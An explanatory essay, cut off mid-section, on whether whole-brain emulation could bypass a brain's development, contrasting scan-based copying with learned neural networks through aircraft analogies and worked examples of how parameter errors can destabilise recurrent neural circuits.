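# Whole-Brain Emulation and Learned Intelligence: Can Copying a Brain's Structure Replace Its Development?

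## Two routes to an intelligent machine: copying a brain and training a system

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of building an intelligent machine by copying an existing brain. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, convert the scan into a computer model of its cells and their connections, and run the model. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Today's capable machines came instead from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until its outputs suit a task.

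Copying a brain is attractive because it seems to save time. A human brain becomes capable through development, meaning growth from a fertilised egg together with years of learning. A copy of an adult brain would apparently have the same abilities without that development. The two routes face different obstacles, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) slightly overstates their separation when it describes emulation as a path to general machine intelligence that does not depend on advances in machine learning. The software that now traces neurons through brain images is a product of machine learning.

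### Neurons, spikes, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to the Allen Institute. Each has a voltage across its outer membrane, which incoming signals raise or lower. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along its output fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at contacts called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the next neuron either more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use, sometimes for a few seconds and sometimes for days. Neuroscientists think the lasting changes underlie memory. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, spread more widely and alter the responses of many cells at once.

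One of the simplest models of a neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, fits on a line:

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I(t)

Here u is the membrane voltage, u_rest the value it decays to without input, I the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance and τ the time the decay takes. When u reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and resets u. The *structure* of a brain is its parts and their connections, and the connections determine which neurons' spikes contribute to I. The *parameters* are the numbers that set how strongly and how fast each part acts, such as τ, R, the threshold and the strength of every synapse. The *state* is whatever changes from moment to moment, here u, and the *dynamics* are how the state changes over time, given everything else. Real neurons need a more complex model than this. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that a model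 of a single neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters or more, and often millions if the model is detailed.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. To make one, researchers embed a dead brain in resin, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that the 2024 map of an adult fruit fly's brain contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. It compares such a map to a wiring diagram, which records where each wire goes and how often it touches its neighbour, but not how strong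 the signal is at each contact, how learning alters it, or how a neuromodulator would affect the whole network.

### Scan, translate, run

The field took its present shape from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written at Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom called it a first draft and based it on a two-day workshop of neuroscientists, microscopists and computer specialists held the year before. To avoid vague speculation about an untested technology, they aimed to identify the technologies emulation would need, the assumptions that might be false, and experiments that could test those assumptions. Their reasons for pursuing emulation ranged from its use as a test bed for neuroscience to the economic effect of copyable brains.

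The procedure has three steps. The first is to preserve the brain, section it and scan all of it. Most workshop participants expected a working emulation to need detail somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside parts of single cells, and for that they wanted images with a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. In the second step, translation, software cleans the images, traces the fibres, identifies synapses and cell types, estimates the parameters, and enters everything in a database. In the third, a computer runs the model by applying equations for neurons and synapses to the database at each time step. The model also needs a simulated or robotic body and an environment, at least over the long term, because people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days.

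This procedure doesn't require anyone to understand how the brain thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom state that the builders need complete low-level information and the local rules by which the parts interact. If rhythmic firing across regions matters for thought and arises from properties of neurons, a correct model of the neurons will reproduce it even if the builders don't know about it. The builders still need some understanding to decide which data are relevant and to test the result, but far less than a theory of intelligence would require.

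The weak point is translation, because an image of a synapse shows its size and shape, but the model needs its strength. The 2008 roadmap listed how much function can be deduced from such images among its main uncertainties. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still counts the problem as unsolved. Its outline of the work gives equal place to recording neurons' activity in the living animal, which the three steps hardly mention, to set the parameters that dead tissue does not reveal. Datasets that combine wiring and activity from the same individual remain very rare.

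### Emulation against simulation

Both documents draw an important distinction between emulation and simulation. Suppose a system has a state x that changes under input I according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and gives the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own functions F and G, *simulates* the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same input and gives nearly the same output. It *emulates* the first if, in addition, F is the same as f once the states of the two systems are matched, so that its behavior has the same internal causes as the original's.

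An emulation cannot be expected to match the original brain's activity exactly. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until two copies behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore allow an emulation to diverge from the original as long as it stays within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent a plausible answer, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues also grade brain models by how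 accurate the wiring is, what share of neurons and variety of cell types they include, how they treat plasticity (change through experience) and neuromodulators, and their level of neuron detail and time resolution. A model must meet a minimum standard to be a candidate emulation, but it can meet that standard and still be inaccurate.

Outside such definitions, people use the terms loosely. Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute that large language models are in a sense brain simulators, but in his own essay he denies this because their architecture differs from the brain's. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems made an announcement that The Decoder reported under the title *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (2026). According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, the brain model behind it gives every neuron the same threshold and time constants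 because nobody can measure them cell by cell. Schons would require at least a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. He knows of no existing model that has all of these, so by his standard no one has yet emulated a fly.

### What a learned system is

A learned system starts without a brain to copy. The usual kind is an artificial neural network, made of simple units that owe something to early theories of the neuron. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed function φ:

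y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The numbers w and b are the *weights*. They typically start at random values, so the untrained network's output is useless. During training, a program compares the output with the wanted one, expresses the error as a single number L, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces L. It replaces w with w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Where no correct answer is available, the system can try things and receive a score, and the program then favours whatever scored well. Once training ends, developers usually leave the weights fixed, so answering a user's input doesn't change them. The largest models had about a trillion weights in late 2025, according to Schons.

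Emulation also involves fitting, because modellers adjust the parameters of their digital neurons until the neurons behave like recorded ones. Newer software does this with the same calculus that trains artificial networks. But unlike the weights in a learned system, which need not correspond to anything outside it, each parameter in an emulation describes a particular synapse or membrane in a brain.

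A machine trained on brain data may therefore be only a learned system. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The imaging will include functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and oxygen rather than single neurons. The resulting "digital twin" will not be an emulation in the sense used here, whatever it can predict.

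### The shortcut claim and the objection to it

The case for saving the years of development by copying a finished brain can now take the form of an argument:

1. An adult's abilities depend on the brain's present physical condition, not on its history as such.
2. A scan can capture the part of that condition that matters.
3. Scientists know the rules by which that condition changes.
4. A computer that applies those rules to the scanned condition has the same abilities.

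If all four premises hold, copying a finished brain yields its abilities without repeating its development. This is the shortcut claim. Nobody thinks the third premise is true of the human brain today, so the open question is whether research could make it true. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a better-known argument in *The Singularity* (2010). In the version reproduced in *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, he reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would be an artificial intelligence. His second step requires both capturing the brain's condition and knowing its rules, and these two tasks account for most of the scientific difficulty.

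Premise 1 is hard to reject for anyone who thinks the brain is physical. Speaking French as a child helps an adult speak it now only through the lasting changes it made in her. Some of those changes may be outside the brain, since Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence of learning in spinal cord neurons.

Premise 2 depends chiefly on whether the brain has what physicists call scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour can be predicted without tracking the smaller details. Physicists can predict a laser's light from a few large-scale quantities without following its atoms, but a model of turbulent fluid that leaves out the small eddies gets the large ones wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has some level, perhaps that of synapses or of chemical concentrations, below which the details don't matter for function, and they concede that emulation is infeasible if it doesn't.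 Even if such a level exists, the scan has to capture the details at that level, and electron microscopy records little about the molecules that set a synapse's strength or a neuron's excitability. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* suggests a partial solution. Because neurons of one type generally behave alike electrically, scientists could model each type once and apply the model to every neuron of that type. This would greatly reduce the work, but it would not recover what a particular brain has learned, insofar as learning lies in synapses that differ between neurons of the same type.

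The rules in premise 3 include those that govern how voltages and chemicals change from moment to moment, and the *update rules* by which experience changes the connections and parameters. A model with fixed connections and parameters would be a frozen emulation, able to process input but not learn from it. Both sets of rules are hard to infer from watching a brain, because different settings of the same circuit can produce identical activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that stimulate chosen neurons and record what the others do.

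The philosophical objections are to premise 4. A critic in The New Atlantis holds that brain emulation and artificial intelligence research share the premise that the mind is a computer. The roadmap requires only the weaker assumption that a computer can calculate what the brain does, or at least everything in it that affects behaviour. Meteorologists assume the same about storms without believing that a storm is a computer. Premise 4 concerns only the resulting system's abilities, not whether it would be conscious.

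The main objection to the shortcut claim is that copying a brain's parts may not reproduce its dynamics. A brain rebuilt from a scan might not think, just as an aircraft rebuilt from a scan of its molecules might not fly. This objection disputes premises 2 and 3, and someone can raise it while fully accepting 1 and 4. Sandberg and Bostrom accept much of it, since their scale of success does not count a complete scan and a complete list of parts as an emulation. But they maintain that the right behaviour will follow if the low-level properties are complete and correct. The disagreement is therefore over how much low-level detail the model needs, and whether anyone could tell that it has enough before switching it on.

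### Copying a person, or obtaining a mind

Some people who favour emulation want to copy a particular person, while others would be content with any working mind of human ability. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, considers scanning human brains and loading the result into a computer as one way for people to keep pace with nonbiological systems. For that purpose, the emulation must preserve the particular person, not just produce a capable mind. The roadmap similarly separates a "species generic" emulation, which has the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn, from an "individual" one, which keeps most of one brain's memories and skills and resembles that brain more than any other.

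The two goals require different evidence. Showing that a copy preserves an individual requires comparing it with the original, and Sandberg and Bostrom propose first training an invertebrate, scanning it, and testing whether the emulation retains the trained responses. A generic mind needs no such comparison, only the ability to do what people can do, so errors that would erase someone's memories may be harmless if the mind still works. It can also differ more from biology. Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence*, allows for machines that borrow only a few insights from the brain. According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, these might be very unlike humans. A learned system competes directly with emulation as a way to build a generic mind, but as a way to preserve an individual it is at best another version of the diary model.

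Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many individuals to cover a whole brain. Pooling makes the engineering easier, but it makes the shortcut claim harder to apply. According to that claim, an emulation would have the abilities of a finished brain, and those abilities rest partly on connections shaped by one person's learning. A brain assembled from many people's data may lack any individual's learned connections, so it might have to learn those abilities itself. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a smaller case of this problem, in which emulators fit a scanned brain with a generic spinal cord instead of the owner's. The brain and spinal cord might adapt to each other, but they estimate that this could take months as the emulated person experiences them, with the simulated body essentially paralysed in the meantime.

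## The aircraft rebuilt from scanned molecules

Suppose a machine records every molecule of an airliner, and a factory builds a second airliner from the record. Critics of whole-brain emulation sometimes say that the copy might not fly, and that a brain copied in the same way might not think. Written out, the comparison is an argument in four steps:

1. A copy built from a scan of an aircraft's molecules might fail to fly.
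2. It might fail because flight depends on how the parts act together, and a scan records only the parts.
3. Thinking also depends on how parts act together, in this case the parts of a brain.
4. A copy built from a scan of a brain might therefore fail to think.

Hardly anyone would dispute step 3, but the first two steps have problems. If the scan is complete and the factory follows it exactly, the two aircraft are identical, and it is hard to see why the second would not fly. Step 1 is true only if something goes wrong. The factory might make small errors, the record might list the parts without showing how they work together, or the "copy" might be a computer model and not an aircraft. Someone who hears the comparison may picture any of these, and some are more serious problems for a copied brain than others.

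### Where the comparison comes from

The version with scanned molecules has no identifiable author, although the ideas behind it are old. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, treated sight as a problem of information processing, and *David Marr's Concept of a Computational Theory* explains his approach with a bird. Understanding how a bird flies requires a theory of how air flowing around the wings produces lift, as well as study of the wings themselves. This point is about understanding flight, since a person who knows nothing about lift can still own a bird that flies.

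In Harvard Gazette's *Scientists ponder sequence of genes* (2001), Eric Lander, a leader of the Human Genome Project, compared its result to a list of 100,000 parts for a Boeing 777, which would not tell anyone how to assemble the aircraft or how it flies. He later used a 747 instead. In The Times of Israel's *This man's work will change your life*, he says biologists have the parts list and are now drawing the wiring diagram, which shows how the parts work together. Lander was talking about genes and disease, and whether a genome contains enough information to grow a brain is a separate dispute.

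The blog essay *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015) describes a hypothetical scan in which someone takes the writer's brain apart molecule by molecule to rebuild it in a computer. The copy would have to reproduce even the concentrations of ions in tiny compartments, which change constantly while the brain works. Otherwise the result might be somebody else's brain, or one with scrambled connections. The essay doesn't mention an aircraft. That comes from Lander's remark, which doesn't mention a scan.

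### An exact duplicate

The comparison fails if taken literally. An aircraft with the same molecules in the same places has the same wings, strut stiffness and fuel. It can fly with a pilot and a runway, even if its builders know no aerodynamics.

Some of the harshest critics of emulation accept that a brain rebuilt in this way would work. *Why we'll never be downloaded* argues that no computer will keep up with the molecules of even one cell, let alone a brain and everything that flows into it, but adds that building a physical copy would do the job without a computer. That amounts to granting premise 1 of the shortcut claim, but it gives little direct support to emulation, which uses a computer model. It only rules out the idea that the right parts, in the right arrangement and condition, could still lack some further ingredient called function.

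"Condition" has to include motion. A duplicate of an aircraft in mid-flight needs the original's speed as well as its shape, or it will begin to drop. It doesn't need last year's flight log, because those flights affect the aircraft now only through the wear they left behind. In *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, the historian Michael Bess asks for much more. He argues that persons, like symphonies, exist only as they play out in time, so an accurate scan would have to record a brain's activity over many years. He is right that a still picture is not enough, but the missing information is how fast things are changing at that moment. Years of recordings could still help researchers estimate parameters that a scan does not show.

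### A copy with every part in place that cannot hold its nose steady

The comparison is much stronger if the copy contains small errors and its makers do not know which ones matter. An aircraft's balance is a good example.

The *chord* of a wing is its width from front edge to back edge. When a gust tips the aircraft's nose up, the wing and tail meet the air at a steeper angle and produce extra lift. The *neutral point* is the place along the chord where this extra lift effectively acts. If the aircraft's centre of gravity lies ahead of the neutral point, the extra lift pushes upward behind the centre of gravity and turns the nose back down. If the centre of gravity lies behind the neutral point, the extra lift pushes upward in front of it and tips the nose further, which produces still more lift. Engineers measure the safety margin as a share of the chord:

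static margin = (x_np − x_cg) / c

Here x_np and x_cg are the distances of the neutral point and the centre of gravity from the wing's front edge, and c is the chord. Suppose the chord is 4 m, with the neutral point at 40% of it and the centre of gravity at 35%. The distances are 1.60 m and 1.40 m, so the margin is 0.20/4, or 5%. A gust that adds 1,000 newtons of lift then produces a nose-down moment of 200 newton-metres.

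Suppose the copy has exactly the same shape, and so the same neutral point, but its centre of gravity is 0.28 m further back, at 1.68 m. Its margin is (1.60 − 1.68)/4, or minus 2%. The same gust now turns the nose up, with a moment of 80 newton-metres, and the nose keeps rising unless somebody intervenes. The change in behaviour is abrupt, since the copy would still have been stable, though only just, if its centre of gravity had moved by 0.19 m.

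A factory could make this mistake even if it included every part. If the airliner is 35 m long, balances at its middle and has its weight spread evenly along its length, making the rear half 6 to 7 per cent too heavy is enough. The pattern of the errors matters as much as their size. If the aircraft consists of 100,000 parts of equal weight and each is randomly 1 per cent too heavy or too light, the errors nearly cancel, and the centre of gravity typically moves by about a third of a millimetre. If instead every part in the rear half is 1 per cent too heavy, the centre of gravity moves by about 4 cm, more than a hundred times as far.

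An engineer who knows about neutral points can catch the fault before the first flight by weighing the copy at each wheel. Without that theory, the builders must get the weight of every part right or discover the fault in flight. The fault doesn't always cause a crash. Some fighter aircraft are designed with a negative margin, and a computer keeps them steady by adjusting the control surfaces many times a second. Whether an error makes the copy crash therefore depends on what else the copy contains and how well those parts work.

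### A list of parts, and a model on a computer

Lander's 777 could fail for the simpler reason that nobody can assemble an aircraft from a list of parts. A connectome is better than a list, and resembles the wiring diagram that Lander wanted next. But he described such a diagram as showing how the parts work together, and a connectome doesn't fully show this because it leaves out the strength of the connections.

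A computer model built from a scan has further needs. The standard formula for lift shows what they are:

L = ½ · ρ · v² · S · C_L

In this formula ρ is the density of the air, v the aircraft's speed through it, S the area of the wings and C_L a number that depends on their shape and angle. A scan of a parked aircraft supplies S and the shape of the wings, but somebody must still calculate C_L from the shape using the physics of airflow, or measure it in a wind tunnel. The scan doesn't supply ρ because it doesn't include the air, and a parked aircraft has a speed of zero, so the formula gives a lift of zero. Even with a perfect scan, a programmer has to add air, engines that burn fuel, controls that respond to a pilot, and a starting speed and height to make the model fly.

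The brain's equivalent of the physics of airflow is the set of rules in premise 3 of the shortcut claim. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls the task of finding these rules "functionalization" and says a perfect scan is useless without it. The aircraft's programmer has an advantage because physicists worked out the equations of airflow long ago, and the same equations apply to every aircraft. The rules for neurons have to come from biology, and they vary between cell types.

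The other additions are less of a problem for brains. Sandberg and Bostrom already include a simulated body and surroundings, which correspond roughly to the aircraft's controls and air. Bess goes further and asks for a full replica of the body in a human social setting, which a copy meant to continue one person's life might need. The starting motion seems easier to supply for a brain than for an aircraft in mid-air. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients can wake with their memories. Memory storage evidently does not need continuous firing, although it may include chemical details that a scan misses.

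### Whether the copier needs a theory

The best-known version of the argument uses a bird instead of an aircraft. It appears in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. The "singularity" is the point when machines far surpass human intelligence, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast for 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes the article as a choice of three routes: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of them likely to succeed by 2045. They expected duplication to fail because even good scans must be supplemented with knowledge of how the parts behave, and this knowledge was scarce and not growing exponentially.

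Allen and Greaves write that for software that simulates a bird's flight in various conditions, "simply having a complete diagram of bird anatomy isn't sufficient"; the programmer must also know how everything functions together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes the same words and connects them with what Allen and Greaves call the complexity brake, the slowing of progress as science meets deeper complications. Their example is about a computer model, and for computer models they are plainly right. A bird's wing changes shape as it beats, partly because muscles move it and partly because the air bends its feathers. A diagram of a bird at rest doesn't show the forces or how much the feathers bend.

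But "how everything functions together" can mean either the local rules, such as how stiff a feather is and how hard a muscle pulls, or a theory of flight. Allen and Greaves don't separate the two when they turn to the brain. They say hundreds of attempts to link simulated neurons showed that a good simulation takes vast knowledge of what role the neurons play, how their connections evolve, how groups of them turn raw stimuli into information, and how this processing affects behaviour. How connections evolve is a local rule, one that Sandberg and Bostrom also say the builders need. The rest is closer to a theory of what the brain is doing. A failed simulation shows that something was missing, but it can show that the theory was missing only if its builders already had accurate parameters and rules.

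The economist Robin Hanson points out this weakness in *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, "em" being his word for a brain emulation. He argues that a detailed enough emulation of a bird's body would fly, whether or not anyone had a theory of flight. Engineers built aeroplanes because, a century ago, they were far better at finding the principles of flight than at simulating birds, but for brains, simulation may be the easier route. Builders need to understand a system to know which details they can safely leave out, so they wouldn't need that understanding if they could include every detail. Hanson gives the everyday example of recorded music and film, since people can replay a song without understanding it, and he expects a century of growth in computing power to make it possible to copy brains in the same way.

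Hanson is right on the narrow point that an exact duplicate flies without a theory, and so would a model with the right parts, the right local rules and modelled air. His argument from recordings is weaker, because a recording repeats one past performance, while an emulation has to respond to events that never happened to the original. Engineers could also tell when a recording was good enough, because they knew which sounds people can hear and could listen to the result. The advice to leave in all the details has a more serious gap, because it prevents omissions but not errors. The copied airliner included every detail, but its tail was too heavy.

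Faster computers do not fill that gap, because a computer can only run the measurements and rules it is given. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) relies on better scanners instead. He argues that people can already scan and simulate systems they don't understand, and that the resolution of brain scanning is increasing exponentially. Higher resolution would help capture the brain's condition (premise 2 of the shortcut claim), but the rules in premise 3 would still have to come from experiments on living cells.

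Kurzweil did not take Hanson's side, though he might have been expected to. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), published a week after the article, he complained that Allen had apparently not read his book. He also denied, in a passage quoted in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, ever proposing to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding what it does. He planned to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's functional modules connect, and then use the methods found there to build intelligent machines. According to The New Atlantis (2009), he had already taken a similar position at that year's Singularity Summit, telling Chalmers that nobody expected to emulate a brain and consider the job done, and that engineers would come to understand intelligence by working on it. The reporter doubted that replicating something at a very low level would reveal its higher-level organisation.

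Kurzweil was therefore defending machines inspired by the brain, and he agreed more with Allen than with Hanson about copying a brain without understanding it. Hanson found this natural, because someone who expects rapid progress in understanding the brain has little need to copy one. He thought emulation appealed mainly to pessimists like himself, who expect understanding to come slowly. The disagreement persists, and a recent collection of views from six researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute describes emulation as requiring both a map of all the brain's circuits and an understanding of their function.

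### Aeroplanes that nobody copied from birds

People also use flight to argue that copying brains is the wrong way to build intelligent machines. In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tyler says that engineers did not learn to fly by scanning and copying birds, and that jets and helicopters are not much like birds. He adds that water filters are not scanned kidneys and the Hoover Dam is not a scanned beaver dam. Engineers learned from nature that flight was possible and took some inspiration from it, but few of the details. Tyler expects other kinds of intelligent machine to arrive long before emulation is feasible. He thinks few people will then want to pursue emulation, just as few now want aeroplanes with flapping wings.

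Aircraft design and the science of birds developed separately. The Conversation's *Why you'll never be able to upload your brain to the cloud* compares artificial intelligence to aeronautics and neuroscience to ornithology, because early aircraft designers imitated birds and later ones stopped. More than ninety years after the Wright brothers' first flight, Stewart (1996) reported in *The Mystery of Flight* that scientists were only on the verge of working out how animals fly. One of them, Geoff Spedding, had used tiny helium-filled soap bubbles to make the air around a flying animal visible.

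Tyler's argument is about which route is easier, not whether a copied bird would fly, so someone could accept all of it and still believe that a good enough emulation would work. So far he has been right about the order of arrival, since today's capable machines are learned systems and nobody has emulated a human brain. But that tells us little about a project meant to preserve a particular person, just as an aeroplane's ability to cross an ocean doesn't help someone trying to save a particular bird.

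Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, takes the comparison further, although he too is writing about timing. He disputes the argument that machines as able as the brain must be far off because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient. In an imagined debate, a sceptic of the 1890s wrongly concludes that powered flight is far off because machines lack so much that birds have, including feathers that regrow and a mysterious ability to steer without crashing. Using data gathered by a research assistant, Kokotajlo plots the power of historical engines against their weight and finds that powered flight came at about the time when engines matched bird muscle. He concludes that engines determined the decade in which flight arrived, and that the Wright brothers' insight determined only who would be first. Evolution would have made birds intricate whether or not flight was hard, so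 their intricacy was almost no evidence of its difficulty.

Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence because it is a single case and his assistant could not find figures for many of the engines. He would like to see other inventions with a counterpart in nature examined in the same way. He also says that a better sceptical argument would have to show that some property of the brain is necessary for the machine in question, and that engineers won't find a way to provide it soon after they have enough computing power and training.

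Kokotajlo's argument applies only to those who are free to leave things out. An aeroplane designer can ignore feathers, but someone copying a bird without a theory of flight has to include them, because the copier can't tell whether they are essential. So the biological detail he dismisses as an obstacle to learned systems is still an obstacle to emulation, even if some of it turns out to have nothing to do with thinking.

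### Which errors a copied brain could survive

The exact duplicate gives no reason to doubt the shortcut claim, and nobody proposes to work from only a list of parts. The computer model with missing rules and the copy with the misplaced weight fail in ways that also apply to brains. In practice, emulation would combine both problems, since it would run a model from a scan that contains errors. How serious this is depends on how much error a brain can tolerate, which is disputed.

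GE's *Could we upload a brain to a computer* is pessimistic about emulation because nobody designed the brain. Engineers can ignore the electrons in a computer because they designed its transistors to give clean ones and zeros, but there is no reason to expect the brain's molecules to correspond simply to a tidy set of logical operations. No conceivable computer could simulate every molecule instead. Hanson draws the opposite conclusion because the brain processes signals, and any signal processor has to keep its signals separate from everything else happening inside it to work. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, he adds that the pessimist's argument would apply equally to bones, lungs and the senses, and that engineers have already emulated some of the brain's inputs and outputs, as with artificial ears.

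The example of the ear is weaker evidence than it seems, because an artificial ear sends its signal to a living brain that can adapt to the device's faults, while an emulated brain has no living brain to adapt to its own. Hanson's general point is stronger, since brains keep working despite changes in temperature and the loss of cells. However, a biologist commenting under Hanson's earlier post pointed out that alcohol and concussion disrupt long-term memory formation, which suggests that this process is easier to disrupt than thinking in general.

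*Will brains be downloaded* raises the more sweeping objection that the physical world is noisy, small variations can grow into large effects, and any simulation coarser than the subatomic level must omit some of these variations. This would be decisive if the copy had to repeat the original's behaviour exactly. *Your mind will not be uploaded*, by the physicist Richard Jones, comes close to requiring that, since it defines uploading as a simulation whose outputs are indistinguishable from the brain's. But the brain is subject to the same noise, and Sandberg and Bostrom's more lenient standard does not require an exact match. An omission that acts like ordinary noise would change what the copy does on a given afternoon without removing any of its abilities.

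Errors are dangerous when they all lean in the same direction, like the extra weight in the airliner's tail, and an emulation is likely to contain some errors of this kind. If software uses a single formula to estimate the strength of every synapse from its size, and the formula slightly overestimates the strength of synapses that excite other neurons, the error will recur throughout the brain and will not average out. Activity might then build up in the copy where it died away in the original. Living neurons can partly compensate by adjusting how readily they fire, much as the fighter's computer corrects its unstable balance, but the emulation will do so only if its builders include those adjustments and set them correctly.

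Copying software between computers is a misleading guide to emulating a brain. Jones mentions an old arcade game that runs in emulation on a modern PC, and Tyler explains why brains are different. Most of the complexity is in the game, which the programmer copies unchanged, while the emulator that imitates the old machine is comparatively simple. A brain has no clean division between program and machine, and most of its complexity may lie in the behaviour of neurons and synapses, which the builders of an emulation would have to write themselves.

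A theory would help here even if, as Hanson says, it is not strictly necessary. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes agrees with the advocates of direct copying that the first step is to measure a human connectome, with as much additional data as possible. But he would then work out how the brain operates before trying to run an emulation. He warns that researchers who did this might realise their scan had missed something essential. Unlike the builder of a faulty airliner, who can go back and weigh the original, they could not measure the brain again, because it would have been cut into slices for the electron microscope. Researchers who wanted a generic mind would have to scan someone else, but that would not help the person who had hoped to be preserved.

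## When a copied structure reproduces a system's behaviour

According to premise 2 of the shortcut claim, a scan can capture the part of a brain's condition that matters. To judge that, it helps to list everything a brain's behaviour depends on, which one equation can do:

dx/dt = f(x; W, p, u)

Here x is the state, W the wiring, p the parameters, and u the input from the senses and the rest of the body. The function f determines dx/dt, how fast each voltage and chemical concentration in x is changing, from these four. Given f, W, p, a starting value of x and the values of u over time, a computer can calculate what the model will do from then on.

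A connectome supplies W. It might show, for example, that one neuron contacts another at twelve synapses. It doesn't include p, which contains the strength of those synapses and the thresholds and time constants of both cells. The voltages in x disappear when the animal dies. The input has to come from a body and its surroundings, and f has to come from experiments on living cells.

Few advocates of emulation think a connectome alone is enough. A better scan could add chemical detail, and recordings from living animals could fill in more of p. Advocates need to know how accurate p must be, and whether brains also rely on something that a list of parts, connections and parameters would leave out.

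### A unit that remembers

A single unit that excites itself is enough to show how sensitive behaviour can be to one parameter:

τ · dx/dt = −x + w·x + u

The unit can stand for a group of neurons that keep one another active. Its activity x leaks away at a rate set by τ, here 20 milliseconds, while feedback of strength w restores some of it. (The small w is a strength, so it belongs to the parameters p and not to the wiring W.) Suppose a brief input raises x to 1 and then stops. With u at zero, the leak and the feedback combine into −(1 − w)x, and the solution is

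x(t) = e^(−(1 − w)·t/τ)

The activity falls to 37 per cent of its starting value after a time of τ/(1 − w). Without feedback that takes 20 ms. At w = 0.90 it takes 200 ms, and at w = 0.95 it takes 400 ms, so the unit works as a short-term memory of its last input. At exactly w = 1 the leak and the feedback cancel, and the unit holds its activity indefinitely. At w = 1.05 the activity in the equation grows without limit, reaching 12 times its starting value after one second and about 22,000 times after four. Real neurons would reach their maximum firing rate long before that, but the unit would already have lost whatever it was storing.

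An error of about a tenth, from 0.95 to 1.05, turns a memory into runaway activity. A connectome could look the same in both cases, because it would show only that the unit connects to itself and through how many synapses.

Neuroscientists use almost the same equation for real circuits. *Neural integrators for decision making* applies it, with the same 20 ms, to cells that add up evidence before an animal chooses between left and right, and varies the feedback from trial to trial to test the effects of mistuning. Eye control is a more demanding case. Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, explains that the brain can hold the eyes in place because it stores a memory of their position, apparently in the persistent firing of a network in the brainstem and cerebellum. According to MacNeil and Eliasmith (2011), in *Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the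 feedback in such a network must be within 1 per cent of the ideal value to match how slowly animals' eyes drift. They model the goldfish version with 40 neurons, about as many as the fish has, and synaptic currents that take 100 ms to decay. With this longer τ, the formula above gives a memory of 10 seconds when the feedback is 1 per cent too weak.

As with the copied airliner, much depends on whether the scan's errors are in the same direction. Suppose the true w is 0.95, supplied by a hundred equally strong synapses. If the scan misjudges each synapse by about 10 per cent at random, the errors largely cancel, and the estimated w will usually lie between 0.93 and 0.97. The copy's memory will then last between about 290 and 650 ms instead of 400. If the scan overestimates every synapse by 10 per cent, w becomes 1.045 and the activity grows instead of fading.

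A living brain can correct the number over time. *Plasticity and tuning by visual feedback* reports an experiment in which researchers rotated the visual surroundings of goldfish in step with their eye position. Depending on the direction of rotation, the training made the fish's eye-position memory either unstable or leaky, and normal vision later brought it back towards stability. The fish evidently use what they see to keep the feedback tuned, and MacNeil and Eliasmith propose a learning rule that could do this using the small corrective movements that eyes already make. An emulation that included the right rule might repair some of the errors in its scan, but its builders would then have to get the rule right as well.

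### Twenty million versions of a lobster's circuit

Other circuits tolerate much larger differences if the differences compensate for one another. The best-known evidence comes from a cluster of neurons that controls part of a lobster's stomach. The cluster produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups fire bursts in a fixed order about every 1.5 seconds.

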